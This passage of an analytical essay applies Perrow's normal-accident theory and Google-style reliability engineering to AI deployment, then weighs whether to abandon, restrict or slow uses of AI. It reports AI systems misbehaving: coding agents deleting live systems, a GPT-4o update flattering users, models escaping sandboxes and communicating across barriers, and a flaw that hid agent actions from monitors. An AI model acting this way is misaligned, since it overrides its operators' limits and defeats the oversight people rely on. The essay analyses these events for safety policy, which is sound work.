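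| Powers | It can stop things safely and make changes that people can undo | It can change any setting |
| Staff | People regularly handle incidents themselves | People only approve what it proposes |
| Use of the gain | The owner keeps the old reserves of time and staff | The owner runs faster or with fewer people |

The last row is the easiest to overlook. Maas notes that people who trust an automatic safety system may take more risks. If an AI operator halves the time a company needs to contain a fault, the company could keep the extra time as slack, or it could run its process twice as fast. In the second case, the process would be as tightly coupled as before, and the staff would be out of practice.

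Owners also have to decide how much authority to give an AI agent. *From AIOps Pipelines to Agentic Service Operations* (2026), a survey of the field, recommends raising an agent's authority to a given level only after tests at that level show that it restores service with acceptable side effects. The network operations described in *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* raise and lower agents' authority automatically.

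These rules are sensible for ordinary faults, which supply plenty of evidence, but they protect much less against rare ones. An agent with a 1 percent chance of doing serious harm in each repair would still have about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 repairs without doing any, and those 300 would probably include few cases of several unfamiliar faults at once. A good record on routine repairs justifies giving an agent more of them, but it is weak evidence that the agent can be left in sole charge when the readings stop making sense.

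## Site reliability engineering and the acceptance of failure

Like Perrow, engineers who run large online services assume that parts will fail. Google developed site reliability engineering to run services such as Search and Gmail on that assumption. These services look dangerous on Perrow's chart because they consist of many programs that call one another, and a fault can reach users within seconds. Yet most of their outages are short. In Google's *Lessons Learned from Twenty Years of Site Reliability Engineering*, Benjamin Treynor Sloss, who created the practice, writes that Google has over a thousand times as much computing power as it had two decades ago and is much more reliable.

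### Error budgets and related practices

Google does not try to build services that never fail. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on site reliability engineering, explains that one improvement in reliability may cost a hundred times as much as the previous one. Users would rarely notice the difference, because their phones and networks fail more often than the service does.

Managers set a target, called a service level objective, for the share of requests that must succeed. The share allowed to fail is the error budget. A target of 99.9 percent lets a service fail one request in a thousand, or fail completely for 43.2 minutes in 30 days. While some of the budget remains, developers may release new versions. If failures use it up, releases stop and engineers work on reliability until the service is back within its target.

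Companies reward developers for releasing quickly and reliability engineers for preventing outages. Perrow thought safety usually lost such conflicts, but an error budget sets in advance the point at which reliability takes priority over speed. According to Google, this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop a launch.

| Practice | What engineers do | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
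| Service targets | Decide how much failure each service can tolerate | Limits harm, by showing where protection matters most |
| Error budgets | Stop releases when a service has failed too often | Limits harm |
| Staged release | Give a new version to a small share of users first | Limits harm |
| Automatic rollback | Have software restore the old version when errors rise | Limits harm |
| Load shedding | Have an overloaded server reject some requests so that it can finish the others | Loosens coupling |
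| Circuit breakers | Have a program stop calling a service that keeps failing, and try again later | Loosens coupling |
| Fault injection | Break parts on purpose and watch what else fails | Reduces complexity |
| Blameless reviews | Reconstruct an outage without punishing anyone, so that staff speak freely | Reduces complexity |

Staged release saves the most error budget for the least effort. Under a 99.9 percent availability target, a broken version that reaches every user for 30 minutes uses up 69 percent of the month's error budget. If it reaches only 1 percent of users for that time, it uses up 0.7 percent.

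Circuit breakers matter because each service a program needs adds to its downtime. A program that needs ten other services, each working 99.9 percent of the time and failing at different times, will work only 99 percent of the time, with about seven hours of downtime a month. If it can run without some of them for a while, perhaps by showing yesterday's recommendations, it avoids the downtime they would have caused.

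Fault injection and blameless reviews make unfamiliar interactions familiar, which reduces complexity in Perrow's sense, but they do not make the system simpler. Google has shut down Chubby, an internal service that many of its programs rely on, in quarters when Chubby had failed too rarely. Teams that had wrongly assumed it would always be available then discovered their mistake at a time Google had chosen.

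### Metastable failures

Some protective measures can prolong an outage. A program that gets no answer usually resends its request, which helps if a message was lost but adds load if the server is already overloaded. The result can be a metastable failure, in which a temporary event starts a problem that the system's own behavior sustains after the event has passed.

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a server that could answer 35 requests per time step and normally received 30. Clients repeated any request that had gone unanswered for four steps. The server caught up after a small surge in demand, but after a larger one it never did, even though new requests had fallen back to 30 per step.

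Once the queue is well over 140 requests long, every new request waits more than four steps, so its client sends it at least twice. The server then receives at least 60 requests per step and falls further behind, spending much of its time on copies of requests it has already answered. The failure would not happen if clients waited longer after each attempt, or if the server handled new requests before repeated ones.

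No part of that system was broken. Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe the fault as a circle in which each component reacts to a shock by steadying itself, which upsets the others. The trading firms' pauses in the 2010 flash crash had much the same effect. Leveson's term "component interaction accident" fits better here than Perrow's "normal accident", because Perrow's term requires several failures.

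In *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022) searched hundreds of public incident reports and identified 22 metastable failures at 11 organizations, including at least four of the 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services (AWS) over a decade. Retries sustained more than half of the 22 failures. One outage at IBM lasted over three days. However, companies publish reports mainly on their worst outages, and the reports were often vague, so Huang and colleagues had to judge which cases qualified.

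Efficiency makes systems vulnerable. In an example from Huang and colleagues, a database can handle 300 requests a second. Its owner adds a cache, a store of recent answers that answers 90 percent of requests, and the service can then handle 3,000. Running at that rate uses up the slack, so if the cache fails, the unchanged database receives ten times the requests it can handle.

### The AWS outage of October 2025

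AWS rents computing to other companies. On the night of October 19, 2025, an outage began in its Northern Virginia region and lasted about fourteen and a half hours. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) traces the outage to the software that maintains the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on.

One program, the Planner, regularly wrote a new plan listing which machines should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, worked independently to put the latest plan into effect, so that the work could go on if one of them failed. The outage involved two of the copies, here called A and B:

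1. Enactor A checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, then ran into unusually long delays.
2. The Planner meanwhile produced many newer plans, and Enactor B applied one of them.
3. Enactor A, relying on a check that was now out of date, replaced the new plan with its old one.
4. Enactor B's clean-up routine deleted the old plan because it was many generations out of date. This removed every address for DynamoDB in the region, and left the records in a state that no Enactor could repair.

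Programs could no longer find DynamoDB. Engineers identified the problem within 50 minutes and restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., a little over two and a half hours after the outage began.

The outage continued after its trigger was gone. EC2, the AWS service that rents out virtual servers, has to renew a lease on each of its physical machines every few minutes, and it needed DynamoDB to do so. Many leases had expired. When EC2's management software tried to restore them all, the work took so long that the attempts timed out, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", and its description matches a metastable failure, though it doesn't use that term. Engineers had no written procedure for recovering from it and tried several remedies. At 4:14 a.m. they limited incoming work and began restarting the machines that ran the management software,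 which emptied the queues.

Safety devices then made the problem worse. Automatic health checks tested new servers before their network settings had arrived, marked them as faulty, and took working equipment out of service. At 9:36 a.m. engineers restored the capacity by switching off the automatic removal.

The AWS outage is one of the best examples of a system accident since Three Mile Island. AWS ran redundant Enactors for safety, and that redundancy made the accident possible. Each step made sense by itself, and AWS describes the interaction between the two Enactors as unlikely. AWS mentions no ignored warning, so the outage may meet even Perrow's later, stricter definition, although a company might leave an ignored warning out of its account of its own outage.

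Loose coupling in parts of the system limited the damage. Virtual servers that were already running stayed up, and customers who kept copies of their DynamoDB data in other regions could still use them. The outage still disrupted ChatGPT, Jacobs reports in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*. AWS switched off the Planner and Enactors worldwide until it could fix the flaw, and said it would limit how much capacity a failed health check can remove at once.

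### Google's use of Leveson's methods

Google has decided that error budgets are not enough. Falzone and Treynor Sloss (2024), in *The Evolution of SRE at Google*, explain that the budgets suited web services that could tolerate losing an occasional request. Google's products now also risk privacy breaches, lost data and other losses that must never happen, which have "error budgets of zero". The company also works so hard to prevent failures that it has few left to learn from, and studying past failures does not necessarily help it anticipate new kinds.

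It therefore adopted the methods that Leveson built on her distinction between reliable parts and safe systems. Her hazard analysis, STPA, treats a system as a set of controllers that each act on a process and receive feedback about it. Engineers ask whether each action could be dangerous if it is missing, wrong, badly timed, or stopped too soon or too late. Then they work out what could lead the controller to do that, including false feedback.

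Falzone and Treynor Sloss describe a 2021 outage at Google. A program reduced the computing quota of any service that was not using its full allowance. It received a falsely low reading for a critical service and calculated a quota far below what the service needed. Google had foreseen that the program might make mistakes, so it delayed each reduction for several weeks to give someone time to object. But it had not arranged for anyone to be notified, so the reduction took effect and a major outage followed.

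Perrow would call those weeks slack, but they were useless because nobody knew that anything was wrong. A delay loosens coupling only if people can detect the problem during it.

Each STPA analysis takes Google's engineers weeks, and together the analyses have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios before they caused an outage. Falzone and Treynor Sloss do not estimate how many of these scenarios would have happened, or how many others the analyses missed.

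### Agreement and disagreement with Perrow

Site reliability engineers accept most of Perrow's premises. The AWS outage supports his warning about backups, even at a company with long experience preventing outages.

Perrow thought that no organization could combine central control with local freedom, but an error budget goes some way toward combining them. The rule is set centrally and in advance, and each team decides what to release until its budget runs out. Unlike Perrow's reactor operators, who had no previous version to go back to, an engineer on duty can also restore the previous version of a program without asking permission or knowing what is wrong with the new one.

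A company can also buy slack. Google runs one of its storage systems in two forms, one with plenty of spare capacity for services that need quick responses and one with little for work that can wait. The second may cost only 10 to 50 percent as much as the first. Perrow treated coupling as partly a design choice, so moving a service out of the category he considered dangerous is consistent with his theory. But the example shows that such moves are more practical than he usually implied, at least for software.

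Software services can accept failure because most of their failures do little harm. An hour without a video site annoys people, and the company can count the hour against its downtime budget. Nothing in Google's record shows that the same approach would work for a reactor, where a single failure can be catastrophic.

### Rollbacks and monitoring for AI models

AI companies can release a model in stages and go back to the old one, as they can with other software. In April 2025 OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT flatter users excessively, and withdrew it within days.

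That case also shows the weak point, which is that a flattering answer triggers no error for software to count, and the user may even give it a good rating. Before the release, OpenAI had tried the update on a small share of users, who seemed to like it. Some of its testers felt that something was off about the model's behavior, but the company had no test for flattery and went ahead.

Rare faults are hard to detect even with the right test. Suppose an old model gives dangerous advice in one conversation out of 10,000, and a new one does so in two out of 10,000. A trial of 10,000 conversations would produce about two cases instead of one, which could easily be chance. A trial of a million would produce about 200 instead of 100, which is clear evidence that the new model is worse, but only if someone can identify the dangerous advice among a million conversations. By then the new model would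 have given dangerous advice to about a hundred more people than the old one would have.

Restoring an old model does not undo the new one's changes. If an agent has spent a week editing a company's records, the company needs a log of all the edits and a way to reverse them, and other people may already have acted on the wrong entries.

### Amazon's outages and AI coding tools

Reports in early 2026 linked several outages at Amazon to AI coding tools, though Amazon disputes much of this. The earliest outage with available details happened in December 2025. According to Jacobs, engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, change a system that shows AWS customers what they are spending. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild the system's environment, which caused a 13-hour interruption in parts of mainland China. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing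 system* adds that the tools reportedly had the same access as human operators, and that nobody had to review their changes.

Amazon attributes the outage to a user who had set up access wrongly. It says the same thing could have happened with any tool, and that the event affected one service in one of its 39 regions. It has since required a second person to review access to live systems.

In March 2026, four serious incidents hit Amazon's retail website in a week, one of them lasting six hours. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that an internal document originally listed changes made with generative AI as a factor in a series of incidents, but that someone deleted the reference before the meeting to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of the incidents involved AI, when an engineer followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal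 wiki, and that none involved code written by AI.

On either account, the December outage looks like a component failure, because it was foreseeable that an unsupervised agent with permission to delete a live system might do so. The wiki incident is closer to a system accident. It required a stale page, a tool that relied on that page, an engineer who followed the tool, and, as Amazon admits, systems that let the mistake spread further than it should have. Amazon has not published enough detail to settle the question.

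An error budget would have made the dispute less important, because it counts failures regardless of who or what caused them. A six-hour outage that stopped every request would use up more than eight months of the allowance under a 99.9 percent target, and releases would stop whether the tool or the engineer was at fault.

An error budget would also reflect a general decline in code quality. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) cites an analysis by CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, which found about 1.7 times as many problems in AI-written code as in human-written code. If a team released twice as many changes with AI, and outages rose in proportion to problems, the team would use up its budget about 3.4 times as fast. It would then have to slow down or review its code more carefully. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people were coming to rely on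 AI so much that they "stop reviewing the code altogether".

### Where the practice stops working

Site reliability engineering assumes that people can undo a failure, notice it, and have another chance. Each assumption can fail for AI.

The title of Nolan's article refers to Alexey Grigorev, an engineer who was using the coding agent Claude Code to update a website. A small setup mistake on his new laptop led the agent to treat the live site as a duplicate, and it deleted the site along with years of course data. AWS staff helped him recover the data. If no copy had existed, going back to an earlier version of the agent would not have restored the data, just as withdrawing a faulty program does not make leaked medical records private again. Google does not apply its error budget to harm of this kind. If a fault showed users one another's private contacts, Google would consider shutting down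 the whole service.

An error budget doesn't count harm that nobody notices. OpenAI's agents were leaving messages for one another two months before they broke into Hugging Face, and a count of failed requests would have shown nothing unusual. Staged release makes this worse in one way, because people have a reason to stop looking when a trial turns up no problem.

Site reliability engineering does not work for a failure that can happen only once, because it relies on studying past failures and on an error budget that resets every month. An AI system that could cause a catastrophe might meet its reliability target for years before causing one. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) was designed for this situation, since engineers can carry it out before anything has gone wrong. But they would have no record of similar accidents to help them find what they had missed.

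## Whether to abandon some uses of AI or slow deployment

Site reliability engineering suits failures that people can notice, undo and learn from. When a single failure could be catastrophic, Perrow sometimes recommended giving up the technology. After Fukushima, Perrow (2011) argued that good regulation, attention to warnings and disaster planning cannot rule out a catastrophe, so societies should ask whether some industrial systems should exist at all. For AI, it makes more sense to ask this about each use, because the same model might underlie both a chatbot that suggests recipes and a program that could launch missiles.

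### Perrow's decision rule

At the end of his book, Perrow compares technologies on two scales, catastrophic potential and the cost of alternatives. The second is what society would lose by getting the same benefits in another way or doing without them.

| Recommendation | Technologies | Perrow's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Nuclear weapons, nuclear power | The risks outweigh any reasonable benefit |
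| Restrict | Marine transport, recombinant DNA (moving genes between organisms) | Society needs them or could gain a lot from them, but should run fewer risks |
| Tolerate and improve | Chemical plants, aviation, dams | Operators already learn from accidents, and modest efforts would make them safer |

*Normal Accidents* ends with a list of orders, the first of which is "abandon this, it is beyond your capabilities". Perrow wanted society to redesign some other systems whatever the short-run cost, and to regulate others even though regulation is imperfect.

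He measured catastrophic potential mostly in deaths. He left out operators, and counted an accident to passengers as a catastrophe if it killed more than 100. He thought nuclear plants, nuclear weapons and DNA accidents could harm thousands or millions of bystanders and people in future generations, and chemical plants and ships usually hundreds. He admitted that his weighing of the costs was "impressionistic".

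The rule covers more than normal accidents. Perrow included dams, even though engineers can usually foresee how they fail. His theory matters to the rule because it implies that better management will not reduce the risk of some systems enough.

### Nuclear power and coal

Critics objected most to Perrow's verdict on nuclear power. According to Ohio University's account of the book, his definition of a high-risk system excludes the main harms of burning fossil fuels because those harms are spread out and happen by design. Perrow suggested "solar power or safe coal-fired plants" as alternatives to reactors and wrote that they had no catastrophic potential. That may be true by his definition, but coal smoke kills people every day, and estimates of deaths per unit of electricity generally put coal hundreds of times higher than nuclear power, even with Chernobyl included.

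Suppose a country's reactors have one chance in a thousand each year of an accident that kills 100,000 people, and the coal plants that could replace them would kill 1,000 people every year. The reactors would kill 100 people a year on average, a tenth as many as the coal plants. Perrow thought it reasonable to dread a disaster more than the same number of scattered deaths, because a disaster can destroy a whole community. That could justify accepting more deaths on average to avoid a disaster, but he never worked out how many more.

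Perrow wrote in *Normal Accidents* that abandoning nuclear power would cause serious economic disruption, but that this might be better than contaminating a populated area. A 1985 review in the *Columbia Journal of Environmental Law*, also called *Normal Accidents*, calls his economics "vague and superficial". A review of the nuclear history *Safe Enough?* quotes a sharper objection from David Okrent, who once advised American regulators on reactor safety: "If you're not [pursuing safety] cost-effectively, you're killing people."

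Another review, *Beyond Body Counts*, reads Perrow as implying that continued use of nuclear power would soon bring a catastrophic core meltdown. In 1985 the NRC put the chance of an accident worse than Three Mile Island by 2005 at 50 percent or more. No such accident happened in the United States, but that is weak evidence against a forecast of roughly even odds. Chernobyl and Fukushima are better evidence for abandoning nuclear power, but Perrow attributed both to avoidable mistakes. That hardly matters for the decision, because people downwind of a reactor are in the same danger whether or not its accident was normal.

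Anyone who applies the rule to AI therefore has to count ordinary harm as well as catastrophes and compare each use with what people would really do instead.

### The rule applied to six uses of AI

These ratings are rough judgments, as Perrow's were.

| Use of AI | Worst plausible accident | Cost of the alternative | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deciding to launch nuclear weapons | Millions of deaths | Low: people decide, as they do now | Abandon |
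| Autonomous weapons | Mass killing of civilians or friendly troops, or a wider war | Low to high, depending on the weapon | Abandon some, restrict the rest |
| Controlling a power grid | A long regional blackout | Low: existing software and trained staff | Restrict |
| Trading | A market crash | Moderate: slower or simpler programs | Tolerate and improve |
| Medical advice | Many separate deaths | High where doctors are scarce | Tolerate and improve |
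| Training frontier models with live internet access | Unknown, possibly very large | Moderate: training in a closed environment | Abandon the live access |

Letting AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons would save minutes, but those minutes give people the slack to discover a false alarm, as they did in 1979 when a training tape looked like a Soviet attack. The best argument for automation is that an enemy might kill a country's leaders before they could respond. Submarines that can survive a first strike and plans for who takes command if leaders die solve most of that problem without requiring a fast decision.

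AI that only interprets radar and satellite data is a harder case. A president with ten minutes to decide and a confident AI assessment may have little more real control than the Patriot crews had. Perrow's rule would support restricting such systems, for example by keeping the original sensor readings available and never using the same model to interpret two warnings that are supposed to be independent.

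**Autonomous weapons.** Scharre's measure, the damage a weapon can do before someone corrects it, distinguishes these weapons better than the word "autonomous" does. A gun that defends a ship against missiles has to react faster than a sailor can, and its short range limits the damage from its mistakes. A large group of drones searching a city for people to attack could kill many civilians before anyone noticed an error. An army can instead use weapons that wait for a person's approval. The rule would support abandoning the drones and keeping the gun, with limits on where and for how long it may fire. Jamming makes the choice harder, because a drone that has lost contact with its operator can't receive approval.

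A grid company can gain much of the benefit of AI by letting it forecast demand and suggest changes, while staff or simple software with fixed limits carry them out. Giving AI full control would add little, and it could bring unfamiliar interactions to a system that Perrow rated as linear. Limiting AI to this role is easy only while the company still has people who know how to run the grid.

A crash caused by AI trading could cost millions of people their savings without directly killing anyone, so Perrow's count of deaths would capture little of the harm. Measuring it in money would raise the rating, but probably not enough to justify abandoning AI trading, because regulators can pause a market with little harm.

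**Medical advice** exposes the same weakness in the rule as coal does. *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes a tool that Epic sold to hospitals to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The tool seemed accurate in Epic's own tests, partly because one of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

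If an AI system gave ten million medical answers a day, and one in a billion killed someone, it would cause about four deaths a year. If one in ten million did, it would cause 365. These deaths would not resemble system accidents, and no single one would count as a catastrophe. But they would have to be weighed against the benefit to patients who got good advice and would otherwise have had none, and clinical trials are better suited to that than Perrow's theory.

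**Frontier training with live tool access.** The rule works best when applied to live access rather than to training. Agents can practice on simulated websites and recorded data, which are less realistic but keep most mistakes from affecting outsiders. OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October 2026 with internet access barred, which shows that it can do without live access.

### Limits that already exist

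In November 2024 the American and Chinese presidents, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping, affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement fits Perrow's rule, but it is not a treaty and provides for no inspections. It also covers only the decision itself, so either country could still use AI to produce the warning that a president acts on.

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014. The talks work by consensus, which lets one country block an agreement, and by the end of 2025 they had produced eleven guiding principles but no treaty. In December 2024 the General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with Russia opposed, to hold further consultations in New York.

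The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in banning particular uses. Since February 2025 it has banned AI systems that:

- manipulate people in ways that cause serious harm
- exploit people's age, disability or poverty in ways that cause serious harm
- score people on their social behavior and treat them unfairly as a result
- predict crimes from personality profiles alone
- build face databases by indiscriminate scraping of images
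- read emotions at work or school, with medical and safety exceptions
- infer traits such as race or religion from biometric data
- identify people in public in real time for the police, with exceptions

These bans protect people's rights, and none depends on whether a system is complex or tightly coupled. The act does not cover military uses. It allows AI to act as a safety component in an electricity supply, but classes such systems as high-risk and requires human oversight, which is close to Perrow's middle category. Governments' firmest bans therefore apply to uses with modest catastrophic potential, while only a statement and an unfinished negotiation address the uses that could kill the most people.

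### When delay helps

Slowing deployment differs from abandoning or restricting a use because people go ahead after the delay. Suppose a company plans to run agents that would cause one system accident a year for ten years. If it starts six weeks late and changes nothing else, it avoids about 1 percent of the accidents, but if it uses the six weeks to build a check that halves the accident rate, it avoids about half.

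Biologists used a delay well in the 1970s. In 1974 leading researchers called for a voluntary halt to some recombinant DNA experiments because nobody knew how dangerous they were. The following February, at a conference at Asilomar, California, researchers agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to the risk. These included sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The halt lasted only about seven months, but the precautions loosened the coupling between laboratories and the public, so a mistake in one laboratory was less likely to affect anyone else. The halt was easier to arrange than one in AI would be, since the field was small and few people were making money from it yet.

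### The pauses of 2026

*OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped a sandbox. About a month later, another research model used a configuration error to get limited internet access. The pause may have closed the routes that earlier agents had used, but it did not rule out others.

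OpenAI then paused training of its most capable models again, this time for 11 days. It had teams of agents try to break out of their own restricted environments. According to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the agents found previously unknown flaws in the software OpenAI used, escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems, reached the live internet and communicated with one another across barriers. OpenAI fixed what they found, tightened its network restrictions and improved its monitoring and shutdown systems before resuming on October 1.

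This was a better use of time than waiting, because agents can try many more combinations of faults than staff can. They also found a flaw in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in February without knowing it was a security problem, but had not released a new version.

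OpenAI says its search found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit while concealing their activity", but routes that take more effort may remain. Later models may also be better at finding routes than the ones OpenAI used. Meanwhile, evaluators from METR and Redwood Research found a flaw that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI says it has patched the flaws that affected its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified this.

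In late November, Anthropic moved the initial training of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident had prompted the delay. The Indian news agency IANS reports in *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* that the company also postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited its own staff's use of another, while smaller research projects continued.

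Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic is using the delay to move more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work, and that it has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. The company says it has also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, but that figure means little unless we know how serious the issues were.

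Anthropic is also replacing outside software with its own. This makes the company less dependent on suppliers and less exposed to their mistakes, but because Claude helped write the new software, it may have the same blind spots as the later versions of Claude it has to contain.

### Amodei's call to pace development

Amodei had set out his reasons in September. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says he was convinced by AI's growing role in building its own successors and by the attack on Hugging Face. He fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over much of the internet, with damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. He proposes three steps:

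1. AI companies give independent evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access that employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, with government help where the law requires it.
3. Democratic governments seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

His argument depends on how people would use the extra time. He thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could not study deception or autonomous action in models that could not deceive people or act coherently on their own. Today's models can do both, and he thinks one or two extra years of research could greatly reduce the danger. This is a good reason to prefer a delay now to one in 2023. But much of the research he has in mind would make models behave better, which in Perrow's terms improves a part. Even well-behaved models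 could interact badly in a system that leaves people no time to step in.

Amodei's second essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), proposes laws that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, limits on AI improving itself, and a slower pace at the frontier. Of these, the limits on self-improvement come closest to decoupling. Amodei wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to help build more powerful ones, and Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. The wait acts as a buffer between generations, making it less likely that a fault in one model passes to its successor before anyone finds it.

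Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each new model hopelessly inadequate. He compares AI development to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon, where the driver should stop rather than just slow down. He supposes that six more generations of models might separate the start of full self-improvement from dangerous levels of capability. Six waits of 14 days would total 12 weeks, while six of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to the lower end of the time Amodei says he wants. Even that assumes research stops during each wait, but in practice staff could continue working with the previous model.

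How much a slowdown achieves also depends on how fast AI was improving beforehand. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Halving that pace would only return the company to its late-2025 pace.

Other critics doubt that companies should set the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial competition is dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow and was preparing to sell shares to the public. Perrow made a similar objection about nuclear power, where private owners had a reason to resist effective regulation and often the power to do so. Evaluators inside a company partly answer these objections, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz,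 in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says they have so far received less access than the companies promised.

### The case against abandoning or slowing AI

Bianchi and colleagues write that Perrow would have society either abandon a technology or redesign it, and that "abandoning AI is not an option". They think AI is already too bound up with the economy to abandon, and that most hopes for a better future depend on improving AI. They want more robust and explainable systems, and warn that it is hard to regulate something people do not yet understand.

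They are right about AI as a whole, but the rule does not require a single answer for every use. The European bans show that governments can give up particular uses and keep the technology. Their objection is stronger when it concerns enforcement. Inspectors can see whether a reactor is running, but almost anyone can download a model, and a country could add AI to its missile warning software without any change visible to satellites, so a ban on a use of AI will often depend on the honesty of the organizations it covers.

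Narayanan and Kapoor object to drastic measures. By "normal technology" they mean one like electricity or the internet, which changes society greatly but over decades and under human control. This sense of "normal" is unrelated to Perrow's. They argue that hospitals and other safety-critical organizations adopt AI slowly, partly because regulators make them, and that governments can write new rules as new dangers appear, as they did with circuit breakers after the 2010 flash crash. They think severe restrictions meant for an uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be normal in their sense. They would rather make society better able to absorb harm and recover, which they call resilience.

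Unlike prediction, resilience helps even when nobody foresaw the accident. An organization that keeps paper records, trained staff and a second supplier will cope better with an AI failure, whatever its cause. But recovery is possible only if the first accident leaves enough intact to recover with, so resilience is a poor safeguard against a mistaken nuclear launch.

Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, not development. The attack on Hugging Face is evidence against this, since it happened during an internal test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI did not plan to release. It also weakens the case for Elon Musk's suggestion, reported in Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public while research continues at full speed.

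The most common argument against slowing down is that rivals will keep going. Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. If a careful company's agents had one serious accident a year for every 1,000 customers and a careless rival's had three, each customer who switched to the rival while the careful company paused would face three times the risk.

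Governments' responses have strengthened this argument. According to *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, an essay in the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge, President Trump rejected Amodei's call for a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to hold back Chinese AI. *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, describes how Amodei paired the slowdown with limits on selling advanced chips to China, which probably hurt the proposal's reception there.

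Perrow answered an earlier version of this argument. In the 1980s, American investors could claim that strict safety rules would let Japan win the race to sell the products of genetic engineering. He replied that the public would benefit equally from Japanese products, and that a lower risk of catastrophe would more than outweigh the companies' losses. His reply holds for AI products that people can buy from abroad, such as new medicines, but not for weapons, because buying a rival's products does not protect a country from the rival's army. It also fails if the foreign developer is less careful and its accidents cross borders, as an attack by a group of AI agents easily could.

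Restraint may cost companies less than they fear. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced its delay, though one day's trading is weak evidence and the shares had been on the market for less than two weeks. Mowshowitz raises the more basic question of whether Amodei would want a pause if every country joined it. If he would, his objection is to a pause's feasibility rather than its desirability, and the remaining work is diplomatic. If he would not, his case rests on his belief that companies can build AI safely, and Mowshowitz finds no explanation for that belief.

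### Four remedies compared

Each remedy changes a different part of the argument that AI deployments will have normal accidents.

| Remedy | What it changes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Abandon | Nobody runs the system, so the conclusion no longer applies to it | Harm from whatever replaces it, and from anyone who ignores the ban |
| Restrict | Catastrophic potential, on which the last step of the argument depends | Accidents that still happen but do less harm |
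| Decouple | The third premise, that trouble spreads before people can stop it, and sometimes the second, that failures interact in unforeseen ways | Lost speed, and safety devices that can themselves fail |
| Slow | No premise directly, but it gives people time to weaken the first three | The same dangers as before, if nobody uses the time |

Decoupling is usually the best first option, because it keeps most of a system's benefits and works against faults that nobody has identified. Restriction makes more sense where decoupling would defeat the system's purpose, as with a gun that has to fire before a sailor could approve the shot. Abandoning a use is justified where even a rare accident would be intolerable and people already have another way to do the job.

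Slowing is the hardest option to judge from outside, because a company will announce that training has resumed whether or not it used the delay well. Regulators could tell the difference by asking for the same evidence each time before training resumes, including which escape routes the company has closed, who outside the company has checked, and how long it now takes to stop a misbehaving agent. Anthropic has said it will extend its delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January, but it will make that judgment itself.

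A dangerous use of AI is also easier to abandon before an organization depends on it. An army that has automated a decision and let the staff and procedures for making it disappear would have to rebuild them before it could give up the automation. By Perrow's rule, this higher cost of alternatives could move the same use from the category that society should abandon to the one that it should only restrict.
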